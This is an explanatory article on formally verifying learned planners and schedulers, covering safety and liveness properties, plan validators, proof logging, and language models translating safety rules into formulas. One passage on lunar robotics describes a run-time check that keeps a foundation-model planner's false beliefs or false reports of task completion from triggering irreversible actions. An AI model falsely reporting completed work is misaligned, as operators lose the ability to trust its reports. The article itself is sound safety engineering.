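# Formal verification of learned scheduling and planning systems

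## Plans, policies and what it means to prove them safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system obeys a stated rule in every situation that a model of the system allows. Engineers first applied it to computer hardware and hand-written programs. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to learned planners and schedulers. These are programs, usually built around a neural network, that are trained to decide which job a machine runs next, what route a robot takes or when a vehicle recharges.

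Such systems are appealing partly because they are fast. Vinzent and Hoffmann note in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that a single call to the network is enough to get the next action, so a network suits decisions that must be made in real time. But nobody can read the reasons for a decision off the network's weights. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) add in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that most work on verifying neural networks has looked at single calls, as in image classification, rather than the sequences of decisions that a planner makes.

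### Plans, schedules and policies

A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a start state to a goal. A *schedule* assigns start times and resources to a set of jobs, for example the first operation to theatre 2 at 9:00 and the second to theatre 1 at 9:30. A *policy* is a function that picks the next action from the current state. A person can inspect a plan or a schedule line by line, but a policy can produce a different sequence of actions for each start state and, where actions have uncertain outcomes, several sequences from the same start state. Following a policy step by step yields a plan. A scheduler can work the same way, placing one job after another in the timetable, so methods for verifying policies carry over to schedulers.

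Suppose, for example, that a battery-powered robot has to do three tasks once each. Task A uses 3 units of charge, task B uses 4 and task C uses 5. The charge *b* is a whole number from 0 to 10, and charging adds 5 units, up to the maximum of 10. The outcome to rule out is the robot being stranded, which happens if its charge reaches 0 or less. A state consists of the charge and the set of tasks still to do. With 11 charge levels and 8 possible sets of tasks, there are 11 × 8 = 88 states.

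Suppose training has produced a policy that charges when *b* is below 5 and otherwise runs the remaining task that uses the most charge. Starting from a full battery, it behaves as follows.

| Step | Charge | Tasks left | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | A, B, C | run C |
| 1 | 5 | A, B | run B |
| 2 | 1 | A | charge |
| 3 | 6 | A | run A |
| 4 | 3 | none | charge |
| 5 | 8 | none | stop |

The robot finishes its work, with one unit to spare at step 2. If it instead starts with 5 units and task C still to do, the policy runs C, because 5 is not below the threshold of 5, and the battery goes flat. The threshold is one unit too low for task C. This flaw affects the four of the 88 states in which the charge is 5 and C is outstanding, regardless of whether A and B are done. No sequence of actions leads from a full battery to any of these four states, so whether the policy is safe depends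 on where the robot may start.

### The environment model

An *environment model* is the formal description of how actions change the state. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) build theirs from bounded integer variables, action labels and operators. Each operator has a label, a guard (the condition under which it applies) and an update. The robot's model needs four variables: the charge *b* and three markers, leftA, leftB and leftC, each of which is 1 while its task is outstanding and 0 afterwards. The operator for task B has the guard leftB = 1, and its update subtracts 4 from *b* (stopping at 0) and sets leftB to 0. The *state space* consists of all possible combinations of variable values and the transitions that the operators allow between them.

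Several operators may share a label. If task B sometimes takes 5 units, for instance on a cold day, the modeller adds a second operator labelled B that subtracts 5, and does not specify which one applies. This is called *non-determinism*, and a proof has to cover both cases. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) imposes the same requirement on a planner: every possible outcome of every action it selects must be safe. In the paper's grid world, the outer cells are unsafe and a move can end in a cell that the planner did not intend. The planner may move right from the start cell, where every outcome is safe, but not from either of the cells where the robot might land by accident, where one outcome is unsafe.

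Fixing a policy removes most of the branching. The *policy-restricted state space* keeps only the transitions that the policy chooses. In the full model, the robot can charge or run any outstanding task in each state. Under its policy, each state has one successor, and a robot that starts with a full battery visits only the six states in the table.

### How a neural network becomes a policy

Many networks in this field are feed-forward networks with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. The values of the state variables pass through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0. The output layer gives one score per action, and the policy takes the highest-scoring action.

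Four hidden neurons are enough for the robot. Let the first compute h = ReLU(5 − b) and let the other three pass on leftA, leftB and leftC unchanged. The output scores are then:

- charge: 4 × h
- run A: 1 × leftA
- run B: 2 × leftB
- run C: 3 × leftC

At a charge of 4 or less, h is at least 1, so charging scores at least 4 and the network picks it over every task. At 5 or more, h is 0 and the network picks the longest outstanding task. The network's output consists of straight-line pieces that meet where a ReLU switches on or off (here at b = 5), which lets a solver translate the network into logical constraints.

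Real networks are far larger, and a training program sets their weights. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward after each action. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The training program runs the policy many times and adjusts the weights to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Mazouni and colleagues observe that in goal-directed problems the reward is often positive at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

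This procedure does not enforce safety rules. A designer can add a penalty for a flat battery, but training balances that penalty against the other rewards, and only in the states that occur during training. If every training run starts from a full battery, the robot never has 5 units with task C outstanding, so training never penalizes the flaw in its policy.

### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

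A *specification* is the formal statement of the rule to be proved. The two basic kinds are *safety properties*, which require that some "bad thing" never happens, and *liveness properties*, which require that some "good thing" eventually does. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) defines both exactly. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and a property as a set of such sequences. If a run violates a safety property, some finite opening stretch of it already contains the bad thing, and no continuation can undo it. With a liveness property, every finite stretch has a continuation that satisfies the property. An engineer can therefore tell from a log file that the robot's battery went flat, but cannot tell from a log file of any length that the robot will never finish its tasks.

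*Temporal logic* is a notation for properties of this sort. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, among them G for "always" and F for "eventually". Three formulas for the robot, with their readings:

- G (b > 0): "Always, the charge is above 0." This is a safety property.
- F (leftA = 0 and leftB = 0 and leftC = 0): "Eventually, no task is left." This is a liveness property.
- G (b < 5 → F (b ≥ 5)): "Always, if the charge is below 5, then eventually it is 5 or more." This is also a liveness property, in spite of the "always", since a low battery could still recover after any finite stretch.

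The two kinds call for different proofs. Safety proofs usually use an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The condition b > 0 is not an invariant here, because running C from 5 units breaks it. A stronger condition, that the charge is above 0 and is not 5 while C is outstanding, is an invariant. A full battery satisfies it. Below 5, the policy charges the battery to at least 6. At 5 or more with C outstanding, the condition means the charge is at least 6, so running C leaves at least 1 unit and takes C off the list. Once C is done, the policy runs B or A from at least 5 units, which also leaves at least 1. So under this policy, a battery that starts full never goes flat.

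To prove liveness, we look for a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, here the number of outstanding tasks. One charge always lifts the robot above the threshold, so it never charges twice in a row. It therefore completes at least one task every two steps, and all three within six.

Alpern and Schneider also showed that a property of the kind they study always splits into a safety part and a liveness part. "Finish the tasks without going flat" is the conjunction of the first formula and the second. The split matters because safety alone is easy to satisfy, since a robot that never leaves its charger obeys G (b > 0). The definition that Vinzent and colleagues use also allows a policy to be safe without making progress. Their policy may select an action that the current state does not permit, which stops execution, and a run that stops before reaching an unsafe state counts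 as safe. They say checking for such dead ends is possible in principle but needs substantially more complex encodings.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Running a policy many times can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none, as Edsger Dijkstra argued for programs in *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a machine that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications per second, trying each of them once would take about 30,000 years. Any feasible set of tests covers a negligible fraction of the possible cases and can miss entire classes of critical ones. Testing is the only option if the mechanism is treated as a black box, so Dijkstra proposed reasoning from its internal structure instead.

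The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception to the rule. If a function has only finitely many inputs, testing all of them is a proof. A computer can check all 88 of the robot's states in an instant. But each further task doubles the number of states, so a robot with 50 tasks and the same battery has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ of them, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 390 years. Random sampling is no substitute for checking every state, because if one run in a million fails, there is a 99 per cent chance that 10,000 random test runs all succeed.

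Policies bring a further difficulty because their actions shape the states they later encounter, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Small errors can accumulate, and a violation may appear only after a long run. The choice of test conditions matters just as much. Tests that start the robot with a full battery would all succeed, but a robot started at half charge would run out of power.

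### A guarantee is a conditional

Vinzent and colleagues define a safety property as a pair of conditions, one that describes the permitted start states and one that describes the unsafe states. A policy is safe if, in the policy-restricted state space, no path leads from a start state to an unsafe state. For the robot, the start condition is a full battery with all three tasks outstanding, and the unsafe condition is b = 0. Written out in full, the guarantee is:

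*If the environment model is right, the start condition holds and the specification expresses the harm to be avoided, then no run is unsafe.*

Any one of the three can be wrong while the proof remains correct. The robot might start at 5 units, and its first task would then empty the battery. The environment model might be wrong about task B, which would take the battery to 0 after task C if it used 5 units instead of 4, since task C takes a full battery down to 5. The specification might also be too weak. If the robot needs 2 units to drive back to its charger, staying "above 0" is not enough, and the run in the table strands the robot at step 2 without violating the proved property. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the proved guarantee to hold in the real system, including these three and the verification software.

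Published guarantees carry similar conditions, some of them demanding. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) describes controllers verified as safe for the first K steps from a given set of start states. The proof assumes that the environment's transition function is known and is itself a ReLU network. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* states that a "guaranteed safe" policy should not be regarded as complete without its assumptions. For models built from recorded runs, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, name the completeness of the data and the quality of the simplified model as limits on what formal checking can deliver.

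In environments that involve chance, it can be impossible for a policy to guarantee that it never reaches an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead sets an upper limit on the probability of reaching one. A policy is unsafe if this probability exceeds the limit from any permitted start state, assuming the worst outcome for everything the model leaves open. A limit of 0 is equivalent to the older definition, under which a safe policy can never reach an unsafe state.

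### Sound and complete verifiers

A *verifier* is a program that tries to decide whether a system, or a model of one, satisfies a specification. *Model checking* does this by systematically exploring every run of a model. If the specification does not hold, the verifier can often return a *counterexample*, a concrete input or run that violates it.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares something safe that is unsafe in the model. It is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Neither property is much use alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "safe" is complete.

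Many practical tools give up completeness to gain speed, usually by using an *over-approximation*, a simpler model that allows every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. Suppose a verifier records the robot's charge only as "flat", "low" (1 to 4) or "high" (5 to 10). Running task C from "high" may then end in "flat", because "high" includes 5, so the verifier cannot confirm that a robot with a full battery is safe, although it is. If the simpler model has no path to "flat", the real one has none either, so a verdict of "safe" can be trusted, while an alarm needs further checking. Marzari and colleagues' table of tools includes several methods that are sound but not complete, and some of the others are complete only when combined with an exhaustive search or an additional solver.

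The term "satisfiable", abbreviated SAT, has opposite meanings in different papers. Marzari and colleagues check a policy by searching for a violation, so a "satisfiable" result means that the policy fails, whereas Mazouni and colleagues use SAT for a policy that has passed.

### Four places to attach a proof

Vinzent and Hoffmann's 2021 slides list several ways to establish trust in a learned policy, including shielding, testing, verifying single decisions and verifying behavior over several steps. If we leave out testing and add the checking of finished plans, there are four places where a proof can apply.

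The first is the plan itself. The learned system proposes a complete sequence of actions, and a separate program, a plan validator, checks it step by step in the environment model before anyone carries it out. For the plan "C, B, charge, A" from a full battery, the validator computes charges of 5, 1, 6 and 3 after each action and accepts the plan. The check doesn't depend on how the planner produced the plan. The result covers only this plan, so the next one needs a new check.

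A proof can also cover a single decision of the network over a whole set of inputs, which is called a *single-step guarantee*. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) gives the example of a boat navigation policy that must never choose to move left from any state in a region close to the coastline. Such a proof needs the network's weights but no model of how the boat moves, so it takes less computation, but this also limits what the result means. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass a local check at every time step and still end in a violation, because errors compound. A policy can also fail a local check only in states it never reaches. The robot's policy violates the property "never choose a task that uses up the whole charge" at 5 units with C outstanding, but no run from a full battery reaches that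 state.

A *multi-step guarantee* covers all the runs that arise when the policy acts repeatedly in its environment model. The invariant for the robot was a proof of this kind. Operators usually care about this kind of guarantee because it shows whether the system can ever reach an unsafe state from where it starts. Proving it requires both the network and an environment model. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since the number of runs grows quickly with the number of variables and the length of the horizon.

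Finally, safety can be enforced on each action at the moment of execution. A *shield* is a component that blocks or replaces actions which could lead to an unsafe state of the model. At 5 units with C outstanding, it would overrule the robot's policy and send the robot to charge. The proof then concerns the shield, so the policy can be opaque. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) applies run-time checking to a robot whose plans come from a foundation model, a large general-purpose neural network. The control software keeps a record of facts that it updates only from physical measurements. It releases an irreversible action only when the record confirms all its preconditions. The safety theorem assumes nothing about the planner, so a false belief or a false report of completion cannot trigger an irreversible action whose preconditions do not hold. It does assume that the sensors are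 accurate and that nothing changes between the last reading and the action. Engineers no longer have to verify a neural network, but they must show that the sensors and the thresholds for accepting evidence are good enough. Reversible actions are exempt from this strict check. If the planner attempts one on a false assumption, the robot loses a limited amount of time and later measurements expose the mistake.

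## Checking each plan before it is carried out

A learned planner can be opaque and still be safe to use if a plan validator checks every plan before the robot acts on it. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A robot can do 50 tasks in 50! ≈ 3 × 10⁶⁴ different orders, not counting choices about when to charge, and the planner has to find a good one. The validator goes through a single plan once. Its work grows with the length of the plan, and some plans are very long (the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves), but the planner also has to write out every move.

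### Replaying a plan

Planning researchers usually describe problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. Its terms for an action's guard and update are *precondition* and *effects*. Given a start state, a goal and a plan, a validator works as follows:

1. Set the current state to the start state.
2. Take the next action and test its precondition in the current state. If the precondition fails, reject the plan.
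3. Apply the action's effects to obtain the next state.
4. Test the safety rule in that state. If the rule fails, reject the plan.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no actions are left, then test the goal.

The validator accepts the plan "A, C, charge, B" for the robot with a full battery, because the charge goes from 10 to 7, 2, 7 and 3, always staying above 0, and no task is left at the end. The plan "A, B, C" gives 7, 3 and then 3 − 5 = −2, which the environment model records as 0. The validator rejects this plan at step 4 and can report that the third action emptied the battery. A modeller can also build the safety rule into the preconditions, for example by permitting task C only at 6 units or more, so that step 2 catches the same mistake.

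The validator's result does not depend on whether a neural network, a language model or a person produced the plan, so the learned component is not part of the trusted base. A badly trained network can waste time by producing plans that fail the check, but a correct validator will reject any unsafe plan. The trusted base still includes the validator, the model, the specification and the software that sends the accepted plan to the robot, since a fault in that software could change the plan after the check.

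### Actions that take time

The replay above treats each action as instantaneous. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator that also handles actions with a duration. The International Planning Competition used it to check several thousand plans. VAL splits each such action into a start event and an end event, puts all events on one timeline and applies them in order. If an action has a condition that must hold while it runs, VAL tests that condition between events. When two events happen at the same moment, neither may change a fact that the other's precondition mentions or add a fact that the other deletes.

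Quantities that change continuously are harder to check. A battery can be above its minimum charge when an action starts and ends, but below it in between. Howey and colleagues give the example of the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times t between 0 and 3. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1, so the validator must check whether the curve crosses zero anywhere in the interval. Howey and colleagues prove that each quantity is a polynomial in time if the formulas for the rates of change use only basic arithmetic, never divide by a changing quantity, and never make a quantity's rate depend on the quantity itself. A battery that charges more slowly as it fills does not meet the last condition.

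### Validators with their own correctness proof

Because the validator is part of the trusted base, a mistake in its code can invalidate every check. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found incorrect plans that the validator VAL accepts, and built what they believe was the first validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

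Abdulaziz and Lammich start with a short definition of what it means for a plan to lead from one state to another. An empty plan leads from a state M to a state M′ if the two are equal. A plan whose first action is α leads from M to M′ if M satisfies the precondition of α and the rest of the plan leads from the state after α to M′. This definition is easy to read but cannot run efficiently as a program. They therefore replaced its abstract sets with search algorithms and tree structures, and proved that each replacement preserves the meaning. Finally, they proved that the program reports success if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid.

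On plans from past competitions, the verified validator was much faster than INVAL, an unverified validator written to follow the definition of PDDL closely, and its running times were comparable to VAL's. Its longest check took half as long as VAL's in a logistics domain and about eight times as long in a domain called "nomystery". The theorem does not cover the parser that reads the input files or the command-line interface that prints the verdict, so users must still trust both. They must also trust Isabelle, but only in part. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020), which applies the same theorem prover to a planner, explains that a small kernel checks every theorem, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle can cause an error message but not a false theorem.

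Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) extended the method to actions with durations in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*. They ran their validator and VAL on plans that two planners produced for problems from the 2014 competition. The two validators agreed on every plan. The verified validator was consistently slower but never needed more than one second. It computes with exact fractions, whereas VAL requires the user to specify a minimum gap between interfering events and can reject a valid plan if this gap is too large.

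### Checking a schedule

For a schedule, the validator checks inequalities instead of replaying actions. Let job *i* start at time sᵢ, last dᵢ and use rᵢ units of a resource of which R units exist. The usual constraints are:

- **Precedence:** sᵢ + dᵢ ≤ sⱼ whenever job *i* has to finish before job *j* starts.
- **Capacity:** at every time t, the sum of rᵢ over all jobs with sᵢ ≤ t < sᵢ + dᵢ is at most R.
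- **Deadline:** sᵢ + dᵢ ≤ Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the latest permitted end of job *i*.

The load rises only when a job starts, so checking the capacity constraint at each start time is enough to show that it holds at all times. For 1,000 jobs, this means at most 1,000 sums of 1,000 terms, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

Suppose three robots share two chargers, each charge takes 30 minutes, and all three must be ready by minute 60. If they start charging at minutes 0, 10 and 20, all three need a charger at minute 20, so the validator rejects the schedule. If the third robot waits until minute 30, the first has just left its charger, so no more than two robots ever charge at once. The third robot finishes at minute 60, exactly on its deadline, and the schedule passes.

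### When durations are uncertain

Real jobs rarely last exactly as long as the timetable assumes. Suppose job X starts at minute 0 and lasts between 20 and 40 minutes, and job Y must start within 10 minutes after X ends. Y must start no later than minute 30 if X takes 20 minutes, but no earlier than minute 40 if X takes 40 minutes. No fixed start time meets both conditions, but the rule "start Y when X ends" always works.

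A scheduling problem is *strongly controllable* if one fixed set of start times satisfies all constraints whatever the durations turn out to be. It is *dynamically controllable* if some rule does the same by choosing start times using only what the scheduler has observed so far. The example problem with X and Y is dynamically but not strongly controllable. If a porter had to set out exactly 10 minutes before X ends, the problem would not be dynamically controllable either, because nobody could know the right moment in time, even though one would exist for every possible duration.

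To check strong controllability, a program replaces each uncertain duration with its worst case for each constraint, which in the example leaves y ≥ 40 and y ≤ 30. The remaining constraints all limit the difference between two controllable times, and a standard shortest-path algorithm decides in polynomial time whether they can all be satisfied together. Dynamic controllability is harder to check because the solution is a rule instead of a list of numbers, but for problems of this simple form, some algorithms run in time proportional to the cube of the number of start and end times.

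Checking dynamic controllability is much harder when plans contain conditions or disjunctions. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger, Posenato and Combi, 2012) combines conditions with uncertain durations to model business and medical processes, in which some steps take place only if an observation, such as a test result, turns out a certain way. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) proves that checking becomes PSPACE-complete once a problem with uncertain durations also contains conditions or disjunctions ("X before Y or Y before X"). PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2016) shows that the problem is just as hard with conditions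 alone, without uncertain durations.

A learned scheduler can avoid part of this computation. Disjunctions typically arise when two jobs share a machine and either could go first. If the scheduler proposes the order and leaves only the start times open, each disjunction becomes a plain inequality and the fast check applies again. The result then applies only to that order, so if the check fails, a different order might still work.

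### Proving that no better plan exists

A valid plan proves that a plan exists. To show that no plan exists, or that no better one does, a program has to rule out every alternative. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) therefore splits a claim of optimality into a solution and a proof that no better one exists. Checking safety usually requires only the solution. A proof matters when a hospital wants to know whether a timetable uses the fewest possible staff, or when a planner reports that a job is impossible. A neural network's failure to find a plan is no evidence that none exists.

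Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, prove lower bounds on cost with an invariant that mentions both the state and the cost so far. The robot shows how this works. Suppose each charge costs 1, tasks are free, and the robot may run a task only if its charge exceeds what the task uses. Let *w* be the total charge that the outstanding tasks need (12 at the start) and *c* the number of charges so far. The invariant is b ≤ w − 2 + 5c, and the proof has three parts:

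- **Start:** b = 10, w = 12 and c = 0, so the condition reads 10 ≤ 10 and holds.
- **Step:** running a task lowers *b* and *w* by the same amount. Charging raises *b* by at most 5 and the right-hand side by exactly 5. Both preserve the condition.
- **Goal:** when no task is left, w = 0. Since *b* must be at least 1, it follows that 5c ≥ 3, and because *c* is a whole number, c ≥ 1.

Every safe plan therefore charges at least once. "A, C, charge, B" charges exactly once, so it is optimal. The proof takes three short checks, no matter how many other plans there are.

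Dold and colleagues write such proofs in *pseudo-Boolean constraints*, inequalities of the form a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≥ A in which each x is a variable with value 0 or 1, or the negation of such a variable. New constraints are derived from old ones by a few simple rules, such as adding two constraints, or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up, as in the step from 5c ≥ 3 to c ≥ 1. Dold and colleagues also show how A*, a standard search algorithm for optimal planning, can write down its proof as it searches. Logging the proof slows the search by at most a constant factor, according to their analysis. For problems with durations, *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) provides verified checks of the claim that no plan exists.

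Such proofs are not always short. *CASP* (2026) considers the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory (that coNP is not contained in NP), no fast algorithm can produce a solution and a quickly checkable proof of optimality for every network. This holds even if a learned component predicts the best solution perfectly, because the proof that no smaller set exists can still be very long.

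### What proof logging costs

In *proof logging*, a solver writes each deduction to a file as it works, and a separate checker accepts the result only if every line follows from earlier ones. The solver, like the learned planner, therefore does not need to be trusted. VeriPB is a widely used checker for pseudo-Boolean proofs. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a procedure in which VeriPB expands a proof into elementary steps and CakePB, a second checker that has been formally proven correct, checks those steps. *PBLean* (2026) brings the same proofs into Lean, another theorem prover, where a VeriPB result can become a theorem.

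Several groups have measured how much logging slows a solver. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) tests PaPILO, which simplifies optimization problems before a solver runs. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) tests MaxPre, which does the same for MaxSAT, a type of problem in which a solution must satisfy some constraints but may break others for a penalty. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) tests the solver MaxCDCL, and *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) tests an optimizer that uses an integer-programming solver for part of its work.

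| Program | Typical extra time for logging | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| PaPILO | under 6% | average on every test set |
| Hitting-set optimizer | 10.7% (median) | 100% at the 90th percentile |
| MaxCDCL | 19% (median) | a tenth of instances take over 4.61 times as long |
| MaxPre | 46% (mean) | 95% of instances take at most twice as long |

Checking the logs takes longer. For the hitting-set optimizer, the median check took 5.88 times as long as solving, and VeriPB finished 712 of 741 proofs within ten hours each. The developers of the MaxCDCL logging consider their checking times too high for practical use. Most of the delay comes from VeriPB, since in the MaxPre experiments it took 6.7 times as long to check and expand the original proofs as CakePB took to check the expanded ones. An overnight check is acceptable for a timetable that a hospital fixes weeks ahead, but not for a schedule that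 must change within seconds.

The overhead can still be worthwhile. In the hitting-set experiments, logging revealed that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had wrongly claimed optimality nine times on four instances, and that an exact version of the solver SCIP had given four wrong results. SCIP is too complex to verify as a program, according to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), so it can now write a certificate for each result. SCIP's developers state that the overhead does not exceed the solving time, and a formally verified checker is available.

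A certificate covers only the constraints the solver received. As *PBLean* notes, it cannot show that they describe the intended problem. For example, the encoding in *The Refutation Gap* uses a symmetry argument to leave out some solutions, and the logged proof does not cover that argument. *RPX* (2026) checks whether a rewritten optimization model, such as one produced by an AI agent, has the claimed relation to the original. The translation from ordinary language to the first model still needs a separate check. *RPX* also computes with exact fractions, so when a schedule only just meets a constraint, it can disagree with a solver that rounds its numbers.

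### Learned rankings among feasible options

A scheduler can also apply the check before the learned component makes its choice. A conventional program first removes every option that would break a constraint, and the learned component ranks the rest. The chosen option therefore satisfies those constraints even if the ranking is poor.

Google's data centres work this way. Borg, the software that distributes computing jobs over Google's machines, first finds the available machines with room for a job. A heuristic then scores them, and the score helps decide where the job goes. The heuristic now in use was produced by AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and automatic tests select the best versions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the heuristic had been in production for over a year and recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

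The heuristic gives each machine a score of −(*p* + *m* + *p*/*m* + *m*/*p*), where *p* is the job's processor demand divided by the machine's free processor capacity and *m* is the same ratio for memory. Higher scores are better. The last two terms favour machines on which the job would use similar proportions of the free processor capacity and memory, to avoid leaving one unused after the other runs out.

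A machine that is too small for a job can score higher than one that is large enough. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −4.875, while a machine with only 3 cores and 3 gigabytes free scores higher, at about −4.67. Borg has already removed the second machine from the list, so the heuristic cannot select it. The capacity guarantee therefore depends on Borg's filter and its records of free capacity, and Google can replace the heuristic without proving anything new about it.

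Filtering is less reliable when an early choice can make a later constraint impossible to meet. For example, suppose one machine has two jobs, a three-hour job due in eight hours and a one-hour job due in two. Starting the long job first breaks no constraint, but the short job then ends after four hours and misses its deadline. To prevent this, the filter would have to check before each choice whether the remaining jobs could still meet their deadlines, which is the kind of search problem the learned ranking was meant to avoid. Letting the scheduler finish and then validating the whole schedule takes less computation.

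### Rejected plans and unforeseen events

When a validator rejects a plan, the robot has nothing to carry out. Asking the planner again helps only if it can produce a different plan, and many trained networks return the same plan for the same input. VAL also gives advice on how to repair a flawed plan. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, by Howey, Long and Fox, describes its use by human planners who write a plan, have it checked and revise it. A system that runs without human planners needs a fallback plan that has already passed the check. The robot's fallback can be to stay on its charger, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stay where it is.

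An accepted plan can still fail if the world differs from the model. For example, if task B uses 5 units on a cold day, "A, C, charge, B" still ends with 2 units left, but "C, B, charge, A" empties the battery at its second action. Once the model includes both possible values for B's battery use, the validator has to replay each plan with each value.

However, nobody can list every event in advance. If someone unplugs the charger, a robot following "A, C, charge, B" has 2 units left after the second action, gains nothing from the third and runs out of power during the fourth. The validator was right to accept the plan, because charging always works in the model. A fixed plan has no instruction for a failed charge, so another component has to detect it while the robot is running. That component can compare the robot's charge with the values from the replay, which are 7, 2, 7 and 3 after the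 four actions. A reading of 2 after the third action is a reason to stop before task B begins.

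## Turning safety rules into formulas, and checking plans written by language models

A plan validator enforces only the rule it is given. In the examples so far, that rule was G (b > 0), written by someone who knew temporal logic. Most people who run robots or draw up timetables do not know temporal logic and state their rules in ordinary language. Large language models can translate these rules into formulas, and often write the plans too. No proof guarantees that the translation is correct, so a correct validator may check a plan against the wrong rule.

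### From a request to a verdict

Suppose an operator types "Do all three tasks, and never start a task on low charge." A typical system then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a problem file in PDDL with the start state (b = 10, all tasks outstanding) and the goal (no task left). An expert has usually defined the actions in advance.
2. A planner, or the language model itself, proposes a plan.
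3. A language model turns the safety rule into a formula. It has to choose a number for "low". If it chooses "below 3", the formula is G (start → b ≥ 3), where "start" is true whenever the robot begins a task.
4. A model checker or plan validator tests the plan against the formula.
5. If the plan fails, the system returns the counterexample to the language model, which tries again. This is a *generate-check-repair loop*.

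Suppose the robot begins with 5 units and only task C remains. The plan "C" starts the task at 5 units, which is not below 3, so the formula holds and the checker accepts the plan. Task C then uses all 5 units and the battery goes flat. The checker was correct that the robot never starts a task with fewer than 3 units, but the formula did not express what the operator wanted.

Raising the threshold to 6 would prevent this failure but would also reject the safe plan "C, B, charge, A", which starts task B at 5 units and finishes it with 1 left. No single threshold suits all three tasks, so a better formula is G (start → b > u), where *u* is the charge the task uses.

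### Wrong, missing and conflicting rules

In a *wrong translation*, the formula means something different from the sentence. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning tool whose users type rules for holidays, weddings and dinner parties. One user required that the cook get at least one snack while cooking. The tool's language model wrote F (snack_given), which a snack after dinner also satisfies. The correct formula was F (cooking_active & snack_given). "Below 3" is a wrong translation by the language model if the operator meant "too little for the task". If the operator did mean 3, the translation is right and the rule itself is inadequate.

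A *missing rule* is one that nobody stated, such as reserving the 2 units that the robot may need to return to its charger. Better translation cannot supply this rule because it is not in the request.

*Conflicting rules* are rules that no plan can satisfy together. The three tasks need 12 units and the battery holds 10, so "finish all three tasks", "never go flat" and "do not use the charger today" conflict. The checker then rejects every plan, and the repair loop continues until it runs out of attempts. A solver can detect the conflict beforehand by testing whether any plan satisfies all the rules. Contradictions in the start state are more dangerous. If a faulty file requires both b = 10 and b = 5 at the start, no start state exists, so the model has no runs and every rule about all runs is true. A verifier that does not test for this case will report any plan as safe.

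### How often translations are correct

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents built on language models. They consider specification the bottleneck, mainly because only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL on one benchmark described the intended problem.

The reviewers graded the evidence for nine principal claims with GRADE, a scheme that rates how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. Seven, including this one, received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The translation claim was marked down because it rests on a single study with methodological limits and a narrow set of tasks. A related claim was graded "Moderate": more than 90% of translations into temporal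 logic are syntactically correct, though they may still express the wrong rule. The review also missed ten relevant studies, which the reviewers found when they repeated their search in September 2026.

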